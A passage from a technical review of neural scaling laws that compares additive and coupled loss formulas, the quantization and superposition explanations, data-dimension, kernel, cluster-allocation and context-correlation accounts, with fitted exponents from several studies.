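Under this rule, more data would not help a network that is full, and more parameters would not help a network that has learned all it can from its data. Real networks behave differently. According to the refitted Chinchilla law, each limit adds about 0.36 nats to the loss of a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens. Doubling either resource alone lowers the loss by about 0.08 nats, whereas the max rule would predict no improvement.

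Michaud and colleagues recognise this as a limitation of their model. Larger networks need fewer samples to reach a given loss, so parameters can partly substitute for data. But in the model, extra parameters only add room for more quanta, and the number of examples τ needed to learn a quantum does not depend on network size.

The Chinchilla law makes the opposite simplification. Because it adds the two terms, the benefit of extra parameters doesn't depend on the amount of data. Videau and colleagues estimated from the Farseer runs how this benefit changes and found that it grows with the data, so that increasing both resources lowers the loss by more than the two separate gains combined. They propose the formula

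L(N, D) = E + (A/N^a + B/D^b)^k,

which has an outer exponent k. Michaud has suggested a joint law of a similar form.

The outer exponent, k, measures how independent the two limits are. If x is the reducible loss with unlimited data, (A/N^a)^k, and y is the reducible loss with unlimited parameters, (B/D^b)^k, the formula gives a reducible loss of (x^(1/k) + y^(1/k))^k. For k = 1, this is the sum x + y, as in the Chinchilla law. As k approaches 0, the reducible loss approaches the larger of x and y, which is the max rule. When x and y are equal, the reducible loss is twice x at k = 1, 1.3 times x at k = 0.4 and x in the limit as k approaches 0.

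Videau and colleagues found values of k between 0.31 and 0.45 on the Farseer runs and SK-Grid, well away from both extremes. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* reports 0.41. In that paper, the coupled formula predicted the losses of a held-out 1.7-billion-parameter model with a typical error of 0.0056, compared with 0.0174 for the Chinchilla law. On SK-Grid, the coupled formula cut the error for the largest runs from 5.2% to 0.7%. But on the original Chinchilla measurements, k was 0.77 and the coupled formula predicted about as well as the additive one. Videau and colleagues attribute such differences partly to how each group set the learning rate and batch size.

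The coupled formula also changes the exponents. The reducible loss falls as N^(−ak) with unlimited data and as D^(−bk) with unlimited parameters. On SK-Grid, the exponent is 0.23 for parameters and 0.20 for data, and the quantization model predicts 0.18 for data. The OpenEuroLLM fit gives 0.20 for parameters and 0.14 for data, against a predicted 0.17 for data, so the prediction is reasonably close in both cases. On the Farseer runs, the data exponent is larger than the parameter exponent, at 0.16 against 0.13, while the model predicts 0.12 for data.

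If the parameter exponent is α, fits to these three datasets put it between 0.13 and 0.23, whereas the additive formula gives 0.27 to 0.34 on the same runs. The fitted floor is also lower than with the additive formula, at 1.14 instead of 1.75 nats on SK-Grid and 0.03 instead of 0.45 on Farseer. A smaller k makes the reducible loss decline more slowly at large scale, which can produce the same flattening as a higher floor. None of the runs is large enough to distinguish the two, so Videau and colleagues do not interpret the 0.03 as evidence that the text is almost perfectly predictable. Estimating α from a loss curve therefore requires first establishing the floor and how the two limits combine.

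An outer exponent can also arise within the quantization model if larger networks need fewer examples. Suppose the rarest quantum that a network learns has the frequency

p_n = p_(N/c) + τ/D,

where p_(N/c) is the frequency of the last quantum for which the network has room. A very large network then needs τ examples of a quantum, as before. A smaller network needs τ/(1 − p_(N/c)/p_n) examples, a number that grows without limit as it fills up. The reducible loss is proportional to p_n^(α/(1+α)), which is the joint formula that Kaplan and colleagues used in 2020, with the ratio of their two exponents set to 1+α.

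In this version, k equals the data exponent, which is between 0.14 and 0.20 in the coupled fits. The fitted values of k are 1.6 to 3 times the data exponent, so parameters and data substitute for each other more easily than this version allows.

### What could count against the hypothesis

Michaud has conceded that no clean experiment could yet falsify the quanta hypothesis. Researchers cannot identify a quantum in a language model independently of the learning curves and gradients it is meant to explain. If they could, they could use the theory to forecast definitely when an ability will appear. Michaud and colleagues point out that one could make this forecast by estimating how often the ability would help prediction in the training text.

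An experimenter could try this with a skill that is easy to add to or remove from a body of text. Halving the skill's frequency should double the data a network needs to learn it. The number of parameters needed should rise by a factor of 2^(1/(1+α)), which is 1.9 for α = 0.083 and 1.7 for α = 0.35. A clear failure of these predictions would count against the theory, but its defenders could still reply that the skill had prerequisites, that it shared parameters with more common skills, or that it was really several quanta.

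## Superposition: when the loss does not depend on feature frequencies

In the quantization model, a network too small to learn every quantum lacks the rare ones completely. With superposition, a small network could represent the rare features too, but with more interference between features. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) argues that language models do this, and that their loss falls as a power of width because the interference does. If so, the loss could follow a power law even if the feature frequencies do not.

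### Squeezing many features through a narrow layer

Liu and colleagues adapted a toy model from Anthropic. Each input is a list of n numbers, one per feature (n is now the total number of features, not the number learned). Feature i is active with probability p_i, independently of the others. When it is active, its value x_i is a random number between 0 and 2, and otherwise x_i is zero. In most experiments the frequencies p_i add up to one, so on average one feature is active per input.

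The model has a row W_i of m adjustable numbers for each feature, where the width m is much smaller than n. It compresses the input into m numbers, h = x_1·W_1 + … + x_n·W_n, and then rebuilds each feature as

y_i = ReLU(W_i·h + b_i),

where b_i is an adjustable offset. The loss is the sum of the squared errors (y_i − x_i)², averaged over inputs. If a row has length one and is at right angles to all the others, the model can rebuild that feature exactly. If a row has length zero, the output for that feature is the same for every input.

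Liu and colleagues used weight decay to control how many features the model represents. Ordinary weight decay shrinks every row by a small fraction at each training step. Rare features produce gradients too weak to offset this, so their rows shrink to zero. Roughly the m most common features keep rows of length about one, which is called weak superposition. Negative weight decay instead pulls every row towards length one, so all n features stay in the model and have to overlap. This is called strong superposition.

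### Dropping the rare features

In the ideal case of weak superposition, the model rebuilds the m most common features perfectly and outputs zero for the rest. A missing feature costs x_i² whenever it is active, and this averages 4/3 for values spread evenly between 0 and 2. Hence

L = (4/3)·(p_(m+1) + p_(m+2) + … + p_n).

This is the tail mass from the quantization model, with the width in place of the number of learned quanta. If p_k ∝ k^(−(1+α)) with α > 0, and n is much larger than m, the loss falls as m^(−α). (Liu and colleagues use α for the whole rank exponent, so they write this exponent as α − 1.)

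Other frequency laws give curves that are not power laws. If the frequencies decline linearly to zero at rank n, the tail mass is (1 − m/n)², which is still 81% when m is a tenth of n. If the frequency at rank k is proportional to e^(−k/400), the tail mass is e^(−m/400), which hardly changes while m is well below 400 and then falls quickly toward zero.

Liu and colleagues tried all three laws with 10,240 features and widths from 8 to 1,024. Under weak superposition, the losses closely matched the tail mass, and only the power-law frequencies, which had α = 0.2, produced a roughly straight line on logarithmic axes. With only 10,240 features, however, the formula gives an average slope of about 0.4 between widths of 64 and 1,024, so even in this controlled setting one could not read α directly from the slope.

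### Keeping every feature

Under strong superposition the loss depends on how small the overlaps between n directions can be. Take n rows of length one in m dimensions and write all their dot products in an n-by-n table. The diagonal entries are all 1, so the eigenvalues of the table add up to n, and at most m of them are nonzero. Their squares therefore add up to at least n²/m, which is also a lower limit on the sum of all the squared entries. Subtracting the diagonal and dividing by the number of remaining entries gives

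average squared overlap ≥ (n − m) / (m·(n − 1)) ≈ 1/m for n much larger than m.

Random directions have an average squared overlap of 1/m, so training can hardly improve on them by this measure.

Suppose that only feature i is active, with strength v. Every other output j then receives unwanted interference of v·(W_i·W_j), whose square is typically v²/m. Without correction, these squared errors would add up to n·v²/m. With 10,240 features and a width of 1,024, that is ten times the squared error from leaving the feature out. The model avoids most of this error by learning negative offsets that lower each output by slightly more than the usual interference, so that the ReLU sets the inactive outputs to zero. The offsets also make the active feature's output a little too weak. Because they must be about as large as the interference, or about 1/√m, the squared error on the active feature is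 about 1/m, apart from a factor that depends on the logarithm of n.

If c/m is the squared error each time a feature is active, the loss is

L ≈ p_1·c/m + p_2·c/m + … + p_n·c/m = c/m,

because the frequencies add up to one whatever law they follow. A feature's frequency determines how often its error occurs, but the error shrinks with width at the same rate for common and rare features.

In the experiments with strong superposition, the fitted width exponents were 1.01 ± 0.05 for exponential frequencies, 1.0 ± 0.1 for the power law and 0.89 ± 0.05 for the linear decline. The last two fits exclude the two narrowest models. At equal width, the loss was lower than under weak superposition. When Liu and colleagues raised the average number of active features above one in further runs, the loss rose, but the exponent stayed about the same.

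### Steep frequency laws

The width exponent is greater than 1 when feature frequencies are very unequal. Liu and colleagues trained models with 1,000 features and rank exponents from 0 to 2, and found that under strong superposition the width exponent is approximately the larger of 1 and 2α. Scaling-law fits for text give estimates of α between about 0.08 and 0.35. These are all below 0.5, where 2α reaches 1, so the rule gives a loss proportional to 1/m.

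The exponent 2α has a geometric explanation. At most m(m+1)/2 directions in m dimensions can have equally large pairwise overlaps, and in the trained models about m²/2 features had long rows with squared overlaps near 1/m. The rarer features had larger overlaps. If the errors on these rarer features do not shrink with width, they contribute to the loss in proportion to the total frequency of the features beyond rank m²/2, which falls as m^(−2α).

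This does not explain why the loss follows the larger exponent. When a loss is the sum of two terms, the term that falls more slowly dominates at large m, so one would expect the exponent to be the smaller of 1 and 2α. Liu and colleagues suggest that when frequencies fall steeply, training favours the most common features, which changes the balance between the two terms. They present the rule as an observation because they have not solved the model. When they used widths for which m²/2 exceeded the number of features, the exponent for steep frequency distributions rose above 1 but stayed below 2α.

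### Overlap in four families of language models

Liu and colleagues compared the toy model with language models from the OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia families, which ranged from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature, so n is the vocabulary size. They examined the output head, the matrix that converts a model's final activation into a score for every possible next token. The head has one row of m numbers per token, and a token's score is the dot product of its row with the activation.

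No token had a row of length zero in any of these models, although the vocabularies are many times larger than the widths, so the heads are in strong superposition by the toy model's criterion. The average squared overlap between rows, after scaling each row to length one, fell roughly as 1/m, with a lot of scatter. This trend is weak evidence, because a head filled with random numbers would show it too.

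Liu and colleagues then measured the models' losses on four collections of text and fitted

L = C/m^a + a constant,

with the same C and a for all models and a separate constant for each of the 16 combinations of model family and text. The fitted exponent a was 0.91 ± 0.04. The toy model uses squared error, but they argue that cross-entropy should behave similarly. Interference shifts each token's score by about 1/√m, and in an approximate expansion of the loss, the lowest-order term that depends on width is the square of that shift.

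Researchers usually report scaling laws in terms of the parameter count N, so comparing with the Chinchilla fits requires converting N to the width m. The number of parameters per layer in a transformer grows roughly as m², and wider models also tend to be deeper. Among the Chinchilla models, N grows as m^2.52, so doubling the width goes with about 5.7 times as many parameters. A loss that falls as N^(−0.35) therefore falls as m^(−0.88 ± 0.06). In both comparisons, depth grew along with width, so the exponents do not isolate the effect of width.

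### Tokens, skills and depth

In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a review of the field, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) object that these measurements cover only the output head, not the intermediate layers. They accept that the fit supports one interpretation of the head, but not that it explains why the loss of the whole network falls. They want a test of whether measured interference predicts how the loss changes when the width or the feature statistics change.

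Tokens are also unusual features. A token whose row had length zero would get the same score in every context, so the model couldn't learn when to predict it. Training therefore strongly favors a nonzero row for every token, however rare. It doesn't follow that a small model has a direction for every rare fact or grammatical construction.

A direction is also of little use unless earlier layers can detect the feature it represents. Shi and colleagues describe a result by Adler and Shavit (2024) that distinguishes storing features from computing them. If only a few of K yes-or-no features are active at once, a layer can store them in a number of dimensions proportional to log K. But for certain families of logical tasks with K outputs, a network design that can perform every task in the family needs at least on the order of K·log K bits of parameters. Width may therefore barely limit how many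 features a network represents, while the parameter count still limits how many skills it has. Since quanta are skills, the assumption that their number grows in proportion to N could hold even if every feature is in superposition.

Liu and colleagues themselves expected part of the loss to come from the layers that process the representations. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, give that part its own term:

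L = L∞ + c_D/D^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ,

where ℓ is the number of layers. They attribute the depth term to layers that do similar work and average out one another's errors. They derive the data term from the slow final stages of training with a softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities. In their account, feature frequencies affect mainly the coefficients c_D, c_m and c_ℓ, and the exponents are the same for a wide range of data.

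For a fixed number of parameters N, the loss is lowest when the model's width and depth make the width term twice the depth term, and the sum of the two terms then falls as N^(−1/3). If compute is also split optimally between parameters and data, the data, width and depth terms are in the ratio 3:2:1. Interference due to limited width would then account for a third of the reducible loss.

The predicted exponents of 1/3 for parameters and data are close to the 0.35 and 0.37 that Besiroglu and colleagues found for the Chinchilla runs. However, in their main fits Liu and Gore set the exponents in advance and adjusted only the coefficients. They also left out Chinchilla runs with little training data, and call the Pythia evidence on width and depth less conclusive than the evidence on training time.

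In the Farseer runs, agreement with the predicted width exponent of 1 depends heavily on the formula. Depth is proportional to width in those models, so N grows as m³ and the width exponent should be three times the parameter exponent. That gives 0.81 for the additive Chinchilla formula, whose parameter exponent is 0.27, but only 0.39 for the coupled formula of Videau and colleagues, whose parameter exponent is 0.13.

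### Absent or noisy

If a small model keeps every feature, it represents rare features noisily, and a larger model represents them more accurately. If the small model drops features, a rare one is absent until the model is large enough. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, found that the same toy model can keep every feature or drop some, depending on its width.

One experiment used 10,000 equally common features, of which 50 were active on average. In narrow models, some features had rows of substantial length and the others had rows of almost zero length, even though all features were equally useful. The features with substantial rows still outnumbered the dimensions. As the width m increased, more features gained substantial rows, until all of them had one. The loss fell slowly with width up to that point, and approximately as 1/m after it.

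The transition comes from a comparison of costs. Leaving a feature out costs the same at any width. Including it adds interference, which falls with width and rises with E, the average number of features active at once. The two costs balance at a critical width

m* ∝ E·ln(n/E).

With 50 of 10,000 features active, E·ln(n/E) is about 265. Having a thousand times as many features would raise it only to about 610, whereas doubling the number active at once would nearly double it. In most of Liu and colleagues' experiments, only one feature was active on average, so the expression is less than 10. This figure is rough because the formula assumes many active features, but it suggests that nearly all their models were wide enough to keep every feature.

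When frequencies differ, a model adds features from most to least common as it widens, as the quantization model assumes. Common features also get more of the space and less interference. However, Guo and colleagues studied only moderately unequal frequencies. One of their main examples has a rank exponent of 0.2, which gives a much flatter distribution than Zipf's law.

Widening the model should reduce the loss differently in the two cases. If rare features are absent, extra width lowers the loss on newly learned features and does little for those learned earlier or still missing. If they are noisy, doubling the width roughly halves the interference loss on features of every frequency. Noisy features would also produce the gradual improvement on most Pythia tokens that Michaud and colleagues attribute to several quanta per token, so the loss curves alone are not enough to tell which explanation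 is right.

Superposition may also change the order in which a network learns features. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*, trained a small network to reproduce a target function of 1,024 features. With as many dimensions as features, the network learned the common features first, and the loss fell with the exponent α/(1+α) derived earlier. When they compressed the features into fewer dimensions, the network learned all of them at a similar pace, and in the middle of training the loss fell roughly as 1/S regardless of the feature frequencies. For α = 0.1, the exponent is about 1 instead of 0.09. The narrow network's loss eventually levelled off at a higher value.

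Chen and colleagues could not derive the exponent of 1. They also gave every feature a fixed random direction of equal length at the start, so the network could not drop the rare ones. Shi and colleagues note that nobody has established a comparable speed-up in language models. Liu and Gore propose a time exponent of 1/3 for those models, not 1.

Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation*, argue that narrow language models do lose features. They trained five student models with widths from 128 to 1,024 to imitate the output probabilities of a Pythia model with 410 million parameters and a width of 1,024. The students' divergence from the teacher fell from 1.32 nats per token at the smallest width to 0.59 at the largest. They used a sparse autoencoder to count the teacher's features and calculated that the narrowest student must have dropped 88% of them. But simple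 classifiers could detect six broad properties, such as French or legal text, in the narrowest student's activations about as well as in the teacher's. Sarkar and Deka infer that the lost features are fine-grained and matter little individually.

They did not look for any of those features in the students, so noisy features could explain the same losses. The widest student has the same width and depth as the teacher and could in principle copy it exactly, so lack of width cannot explain its remaining 0.59 nats. The students trained on only about half a billion tokens, which may explain part of the gap at every width.

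Their measurements do allow a rough estimate of the critical width. In the teacher's middle layer, an average token activated about E = 218 of the n = 28,665 atoms. This makes E·ln(n/E) about 1,065, almost the same as the model's actual width. But the formula of Guo and colleagues does not specify a constant factor, and unequal frequencies raise the critical width. The number of active atoms also depends on how strongly the autoencoder penalises activity. We therefore cannot tell from this estimate whether a model of this size is missing its rarest features or represents them with noise.

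## Other sources of a power law in the data

Superposition could produce a power-law loss with almost any data. Other explanations attribute the power law to a property of the data other than the frequencies of separate features, such as the number of dimensions in which the data vary or the distance over which words influence one another. Some of these are compatible with the frequency explanation, and others would make it unnecessary.

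### Smooth functions and the dimension of the data

Sharma and Kaplan treated a trained network as an approximation to a smooth function. Brill (2024) describes and extends their argument in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*. An input such as an image has many coordinates, but natural inputs may lie close to a surface with far fewer dimensions, d. Suppose a network divides this surface into N cells, one for each unit of capacity, and makes a constant prediction in each. Halving the width of the cells requires 2^d times as many cells, so the width is proportional to N^(−1/d). The error in a cell is proportional to its width, so the squared error falls as N^(−2/d). A network of ReLU units can instead fit a sloping plane in each cell. The error is then proportional to the square of the width, and the squared error falls as N^(−4/d).

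In ten dimensions, halving the width of the cells takes 1,024 times as many cells and cuts the squared error by a factor of 16. The error falls faster if the function is unusually simple, so 4/d is the smallest exponent such a network should have. A measured exponent of 0.35 would imply at least 11 dimensions, and one of 0.083 at least 48. Testing the theory requires a separate measurement of d.

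The same geometry applies to data. With D examples spread over the surface, the distance from a new input to the nearest example is proportional to D^(−1/d), so the parameter and data exponents should be equal. Besiroglu and colleagues obtained nearly equal exponents for the Chinchilla runs, which is consistent with this.

This account does not require a list of skills. Under this account, extra capacity makes predictions slightly better everywhere, which would explain why the loss on most individual tokens declines gradually, but not why an ability would appear suddenly. It is also unclear what the surface would be for text. Barkeshli and colleagues point out that their own training data, which are sequences of discrete tokens, have no obvious surface.

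### Kernel spectra

One can also write a smooth function as a sum of waves, ranked from longest to shortest. In d dimensions, the number of waves with a wavelength of at least w grows as w^(−d), so the k-th longest wavelength is proportional to k^(−1/d). If the sum of the squared amplitudes of all waves shorter than w is proportional to w^s, where a larger s means a smoother function, then the sum beyond the k-th wave falls as k^(−s/d). This is like the tail mass in the quantization model, with waves in place of quanta and α = s/d.

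Kernel regression makes this idea rigorous. It predicts the output for a new input from the training outputs, using a fixed formula, the kernel, to measure how similar two inputs are. The kernel determines a list of component functions, ranked by eigenvalue, and the method learns those with the largest eigenvalues first. In the standard noise-free case, D examples are enough to learn roughly the first D components. The remaining loss is the sum of the squared strengths of the later components in the target function. If the squared strength of the k-th component falls as k^(−(1+α)), this sum falls as D^(−α). Barkeshli and colleagues cite many studies that derive power-law losses from power laws in the data in this way.

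Kernel regression is the closest rigorous analogue of the quantization model, because its order of learning is derived rather than assumed. The data exponent is α for kernel regression but α/(1+α) for quanta, because every example in kernel regression carries some information about every component, whereas most examples do not involve a given rare quantum.

The components are also fixed before training starts, whereas language models learn features of grammar and meaning during training. Cagnetta and colleagues argue that theories with fixed features therefore offer limited guidance about how these models scale.

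### Dividing capacity among clusters

A language model may have to write a sonnet, complete a program and choose a chess move, and a single smooth function seems a poor description of all three. Brill assumes that the data form separate clusters, each with its own smooth function. This assumption combines the two explanations, since clusters have frequencies, as quanta do, and a network can learn each cluster's function with varying degrees of accuracy.

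Let p_k be the fraction of samples in the k-th most common cluster, and let n_k be the capacity that the network devotes to it. The cluster adds p_k·n_k^(−β) to the loss, where β is 4/d for a network that fits planes. The best network minimises

p_1·n_1^(−β) + p_2·n_2^(−β) + …, subject to n_1 + n_2 + … = N.

Adding a little capacity to the k-th cluster reduces the loss at a rate of β·p_k·n_k^(−(1+β)). If this rate were higher for one cluster than for another, moving capacity to the first would lower the loss. At the minimum the rates are therefore equal, which gives

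n_k ∝ p_k^(1/(1+β)).

When β = 1, a cluster that is 100 times as common gets 10 times as much capacity. The same calculation applies to dictionaries if n_k counts the atoms that represent one feature.

With p_k ∝ k^(−(1+α)), the capacity falls with rank as k^(−q), where q = (1+α)/(1+β). The rule cannot continue forever, because with less than one unit of capacity the formula gives a loss above p_k, which is the loss from ignoring the cluster altogether. Brill therefore ends the list at the rank k* where the capacity reaches about one unit, so that n_k = (k*/k)^q up to that rank and zero beyond it. (The exact minimum ends the list at (1+β)^(1/β) units, which is 2 when β = 1, but this changes only constants.)

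If α is smaller than β, then q is below 1, and adding up the capacities gives N ≈ k*/(1 − q), so the number of clusters learned, k*, grows in proportion to N. The clusters beyond k* contribute p_1 k*^(−α)/α to the loss, and those up to k* contribute about p_1 k*^(−α)/(1 − q). Both therefore fall as N^(−α).

If α is larger than β, q is above 1, and the most common clusters take up most of the capacity. Then N ≈ ζ(q)·k*^q, where ζ is the Riemann zeta function. The learned clusters contribute a term proportional to k*^(−qβ), and therefore to N^(−β). The unlearned clusters contribute a term proportional to N^(−α/q), which falls faster, so the total eventually falls as N^(−β).

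The parameter exponent is thus the smaller of α and β. When the two are equal, the loss falls as N^(−α) times a power of ln N. If α = 0.083, frequencies determine the exponent when the clusters have fewer than 48 dimensions. If frequencies fall more steeply than that, most of a larger network's extra capacity may go to common clusters, much as it did for wider networks in *Why Larger Models Learn More*.

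Even when α determines the exponent, some of the remaining loss comes from clusters that the network has learned but still predicts imperfectly. For α = 0.35 and β = 1, these clusters account for slightly more than half of it. In the quantization model, by contrast, learned quanta contribute nothing to the reducible loss.

### Examples cannot be moved between clusters

A network can divide its capacity among the clusters in different ways, but a random dataset of D examples always contains about D·p_k examples of the k-th cluster. Each cluster with at least one example adds p_k·(D·p_k)^(−β) to the loss, and each of the others adds p_k. The boundary between the two groups lies at a rank proportional to D^(1/(1+α)), as it does for Hutter's learner. Summing these terms as before gives a data exponent equal to the smaller of α/(1+α) and β.

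When β lies between α/(1+α) and α, the parameter exponent is β and the data exponent is α/(1+α). This could explain the narrow gap between the two exponents in the three newer Chinchilla fits to text. Matching the OpenEuroLLM fit, which has a parameter exponent of 0.28 and a data exponent of 0.25, requires β = 0.28, α = 0.33 and clusters of about 14 dimensions. This agreement is weak evidence, because α and β can be adjusted to match many pairs of exponents.

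Choosing how many examples to draw from each cluster would pose the same problem for an experimenter as dividing up a network's capacity. The data exponent would rise from α/(1+α) to α if β is larger than α. With α = 0.35 and a sufficiently large β, cutting the reducible loss tenfold would take about 720 times as much data instead of 7,200 times. Brill suggests that sampling small clusters more often might improve data scaling. A gain of this size would support the frequency explanation, because smooth approximation of a single surface gives no comparable reason to expect it.

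### Whether percolation produces the right cluster sizes

The calculation so far assumes that cluster sizes follow a power law. Brill tries to derive this from percolation theory, which studies the clusters that form when neighbouring points on a grid are joined at random. In his model, each point is a possible input, and two neighbouring points are joined if the same function works for both. The clusters are small if few pairs are joined, but if many are joined, one giant cluster dominates and the model reduces to Sharma and Kaplan's. At the threshold between these two cases, the number of clusters of size s falls as s^(−5/2) in a grid of six or more dimensions, and each cluster has an intrinsic dimension of 4. For a ReLU network, β is then 1.

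Brill concludes that cluster size falls with rank as k^(−2), so that α = 1, but this step appears to contain a counting error. A cluster's rank is the number of clusters of at least its size, as in Newman's argument about words, and this number falls with size s as s^(−3/2). Brill instead takes rank to be proportional to the share of points in those clusters, which falls as s^(−1/2). If rank counts clusters, cluster size falls only as k^(−2/3), so α = −1/3. Small clusters would then contain most of the points, and learning the large ones would not produce the claimed power law.

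The clusters in Brill's simulated test data do have sizes close to k^(−2), but this is because of how he sampled them. He grew each cluster outwards from a starting point, and a randomly chosen point is more likely to belong to a large cluster than to a small one. His dataset therefore contains more large clusters than he would have found by counting the clusters on a grid.

The tests still check the allocation calculation. Brill used nearest-neighbour regression, for which β is 0.5. This method gives each new point the value of the closest training point, with a correction for distance. He tried 2,000 ways of dividing 500 units of capacity among the clusters, and the best ones were close to the predicted optimum. The losses over 50 simulated datasets also matched the predicted curves. However, Brill gave the method the cluster of every point and the exact distances within each cluster, and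 he fitted a separate capacity factor for each cluster. He did not test a neural network, which would have to find the clusters itself.

Percolation also does not explain why natural data would lie near the threshold. Brill suggests that people select learnable datasets, since data far below the threshold would look random, and far above it the single function would have too many dimensions. This plausibly explains which datasets people choose, but not why the clusters in them should have particular sizes. The allocation result does not depend on percolation, because it holds for any positive α.

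### Correlations between distant words

Cagnetta and colleagues derive the data exponent from two properties of text that can be measured directly. One is how much additional context helps. Let H_n be the conditional entropy of the next token given the previous n tokens, which is the lowest average loss that any predictor could reach with that much context. They assume that H_n approaches its limit H∞ as

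H_n − H∞ ∝ n^(−γ).

The other property is how quickly the statistical connection between two tokens weakens with distance. For each pair of tokens, one can take the probability that they occur n positions apart and subtract the probability expected if they were independent. These differences form a table, and its largest singular value measures the strongest correlation at that distance. This value falls as n^(−κ). (Cagnetta and colleagues write β for κ.)

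With D training tokens, sampling noise in the table is proportional to D^(−1/2). A correlation at distance n becomes visible only when n^(−κ) exceeds the noise, so the longest usable context n* grows as D^(1/(2κ)). If the network makes good use of all the context up to n*, its loss is close to H_(n*), and the reducible loss falls as

D^(−γ/(2κ)).

Cagnetta and colleagues tested the formula on TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by language models, and on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. For TinyStories, γ is 0.325 and κ is 0.88, so doubling the usable context takes about 3.4 times as much data and lowers the loss by about 20%. The table gives 95% intervals for the measured exponents, from fits to the five smallest datasets and to all the points they used.

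| Text | γ | κ | Predicted data exponent | Measured, five points | Measured, all points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.177–0.195 | 0.149–0.175 |
| WikiText | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 ± 0.025 | 0.132–0.155 | 0.147–0.161 |

The agreement is good, although the measured slope for TinyStories declines as more points are included in the fit. Cagnetta and colleagues expect this once the usable context approaches the maximum the network can read. They also separated the loss by context length. When they rescaled the curves for different lengths using the measured γ and κ, the curves almost coincided. For one type of network, however, the curves matched best with κ at about 0.65. The formula would then give an exponent of 0.25, well above the slope of that network's loss.

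The estimate of the entropy exponent γ depends more on the networks than the estimate of κ does. Almost every long context occurs only once, so Cagnetta and colleagues could not calculate H_n for long contexts by counting and instead estimated it from the losses of trained models. Different kinds of models gave similar values, which suggests that γ is a property of the text. They fitted both γ and the learning curves without subtracting a floor, so the predicted and measured exponents can be compared with each other, but not with the Chinchilla exponents, which describe the loss above a fitted floor.

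Feature frequencies could still matter if the network learned to use the available context slowly. The excess loss within that context would then fall with a smaller exponent, which would determine the slope. In TinyStories, for contexts of up to 12 tokens, this excess fell faster than the predicted 0.185. If the excess comes from features with power-law frequencies, α/(1+α) must be above 0.185 and α above 0.23. Rare features may matter more in web text, which is much more varied than stories for children. The usable context in these experiments was also only a few tens of tokens, and it is not known whether the formula works at the scale of current language models.

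### From Zipf's law to a limit on scaling

*From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (Dębowski, 2025) examines what a power law in frequencies implies for any learner, whatever its architecture or training method. The proof has three steps, each with its own assumptions.

The first step is to work out how vocabulary grows. If items have frequencies p_k ∝ k^(−(1+α)), the number of distinct items in D independent draws is proportional to D^(1/(1+α)), which is Heaps' law. The chance that the next draw is new falls as D^(−α/(1+α)), the same as Hutter's error curve. Words in real text are not independent draws, because a word that has just occurred is likely to occur again soon. Dębowski allows for this by assuming that the chance of the k-th item recurring at any given later position is at most a constant times p_k^δ. For independent draws δ = 1, and natural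 language may need a smaller value. The chance of a new item then falls no faster than D^(−α/((1+α)δ)). With α = 0.25, the exponent is −0.2 for δ = 1 and −0.4 for δ = 0.5.

The next step is from vocabulary to entropy. If each new token added the same amount of unpredictable information h, a block of t tokens would have an entropy of h·t. Hilberg's hypothesis is that the entropy of a text exceeds h·t by an amount that grows as t^b, with b between 0 and 1. To derive this, Dębowski assumes that text is a Santa Fe process, in which each token names a fact and gives its value. A token might state, for example, that the answer to question 17 is "yes". There are infinitely many facts, and their values never change. A fact's value is new information when the text first mentions it and predictable afterwards, so the additional entropy grows at least as fast as the number of distinct facts. For δ =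 1 this gives b = 1/(1+α).

The strongest assumption in the proof is that every fact adds at least a fixed amount of information that the earlier facts on the list do not reveal. This limits how far a learner can infer new facts from old ones, but much of what a network learns from text may be rules that make new facts easier to predict. Dębowski regards the Santa Fe process as a mathematical abstraction, not a literal description of language.

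In the last step, a learner trained on D tokens cannot know facts that those tokens do not contain, and a learner with limited storage cannot retain all the facts it has met. For δ = 1 this gives

a_D ≤ α/(1+α) and a_N ≤ α,

where N now stands for the amount of information that the model can store, which need not be proportional to its number of parameters. These are the exponents of the quantization model, but here they are upper limits. A network can scale more slowly, and the proof does not show that any network reaches them. It also uses the worst expected loss over all later stretches of text, not the usual average. Dębowski derives a similar limit for compute but considers its main assumption more fragile.

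Compression programs give an estimate of about 0.8 for b in natural language, which corresponds to α = 0.25 and limits of 0.2 for data and 0.25 for parameters. On SK-Grid, the exponents from the coupled formula of Videau and colleagues are close to both limits, while those from the additive Chinchilla formula are well above them. If the estimate and the assumptions are right, the additive exponents are too high. However, the estimate is uncertain because it partly measures how quickly the compression program improves as it reads more text.

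Dębowski's limit is consistent with the formula of Cagnetta and colleagues. If the additional entropy of a block grows as t^b, the conditional entropy H_n approaches its asymptotic value as n^(−(1−b)), so γ = 1 − b and the upper limit on the data exponent is γ. Cagnetta and colleagues predict exponents of 0.185 and 0.141, well below their measured γ of 0.325 and 0.265, because their networks need a number of training tokens proportional to n^(2κ) to use a context of length n, whereas the limit would allow a number proportional to n.

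### Random walks without a power law

Barkeshli and colleagues instead removed the power law from the data. In their main experiment, they generated a graph with 8,192 nodes and about 53,000 connections by joining every pair of nodes with the same small probability. Each node has about 13 neighbours, with little variation. Each training sequence is a random walk on the graph, in which every neighbour of the current node is equally likely to come next. The nodes are the tokens, so the model is trained to predict the next node, whose probabilities depend only on the current node. Neither the node frequencies nor the transition probabilities follow a power law, and correlations between nodes fall exponentially with distance.

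They trained two-layer transformers of different sizes on different amounts of data, in a single pass, and fitted each loss curve with its own floor. The loss still followed approximate power laws, with a mean exponent of 1.03 for parameters at a fixed amount of data and 0.75 for data at a fixed model size. They also fitted exponential curves, but the squared errors were about seven times larger than those of the power-law fits for parameters and 24 times larger for data.

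Sampling noise alone could produce a power law in data on this task. The task amounts to learning a table of about 107,000 transition probabilities, and a program that counted transitions would have a reducible loss that falls as 1/D. Hutter's analysis gives the same result for equally common features with noisy labels. This leaves unexplained why the transformers improve more slowly than counting, and why the loss also falls as a power of model size. Interference from superposition is one possible reason for the power law in model size.

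Barkeshli and colleagues then made the data more like language. They trained the same kind of network on sequences from a bigram model of web text, on text generated by one-layer and two-layer transformers, and on the web text itself.

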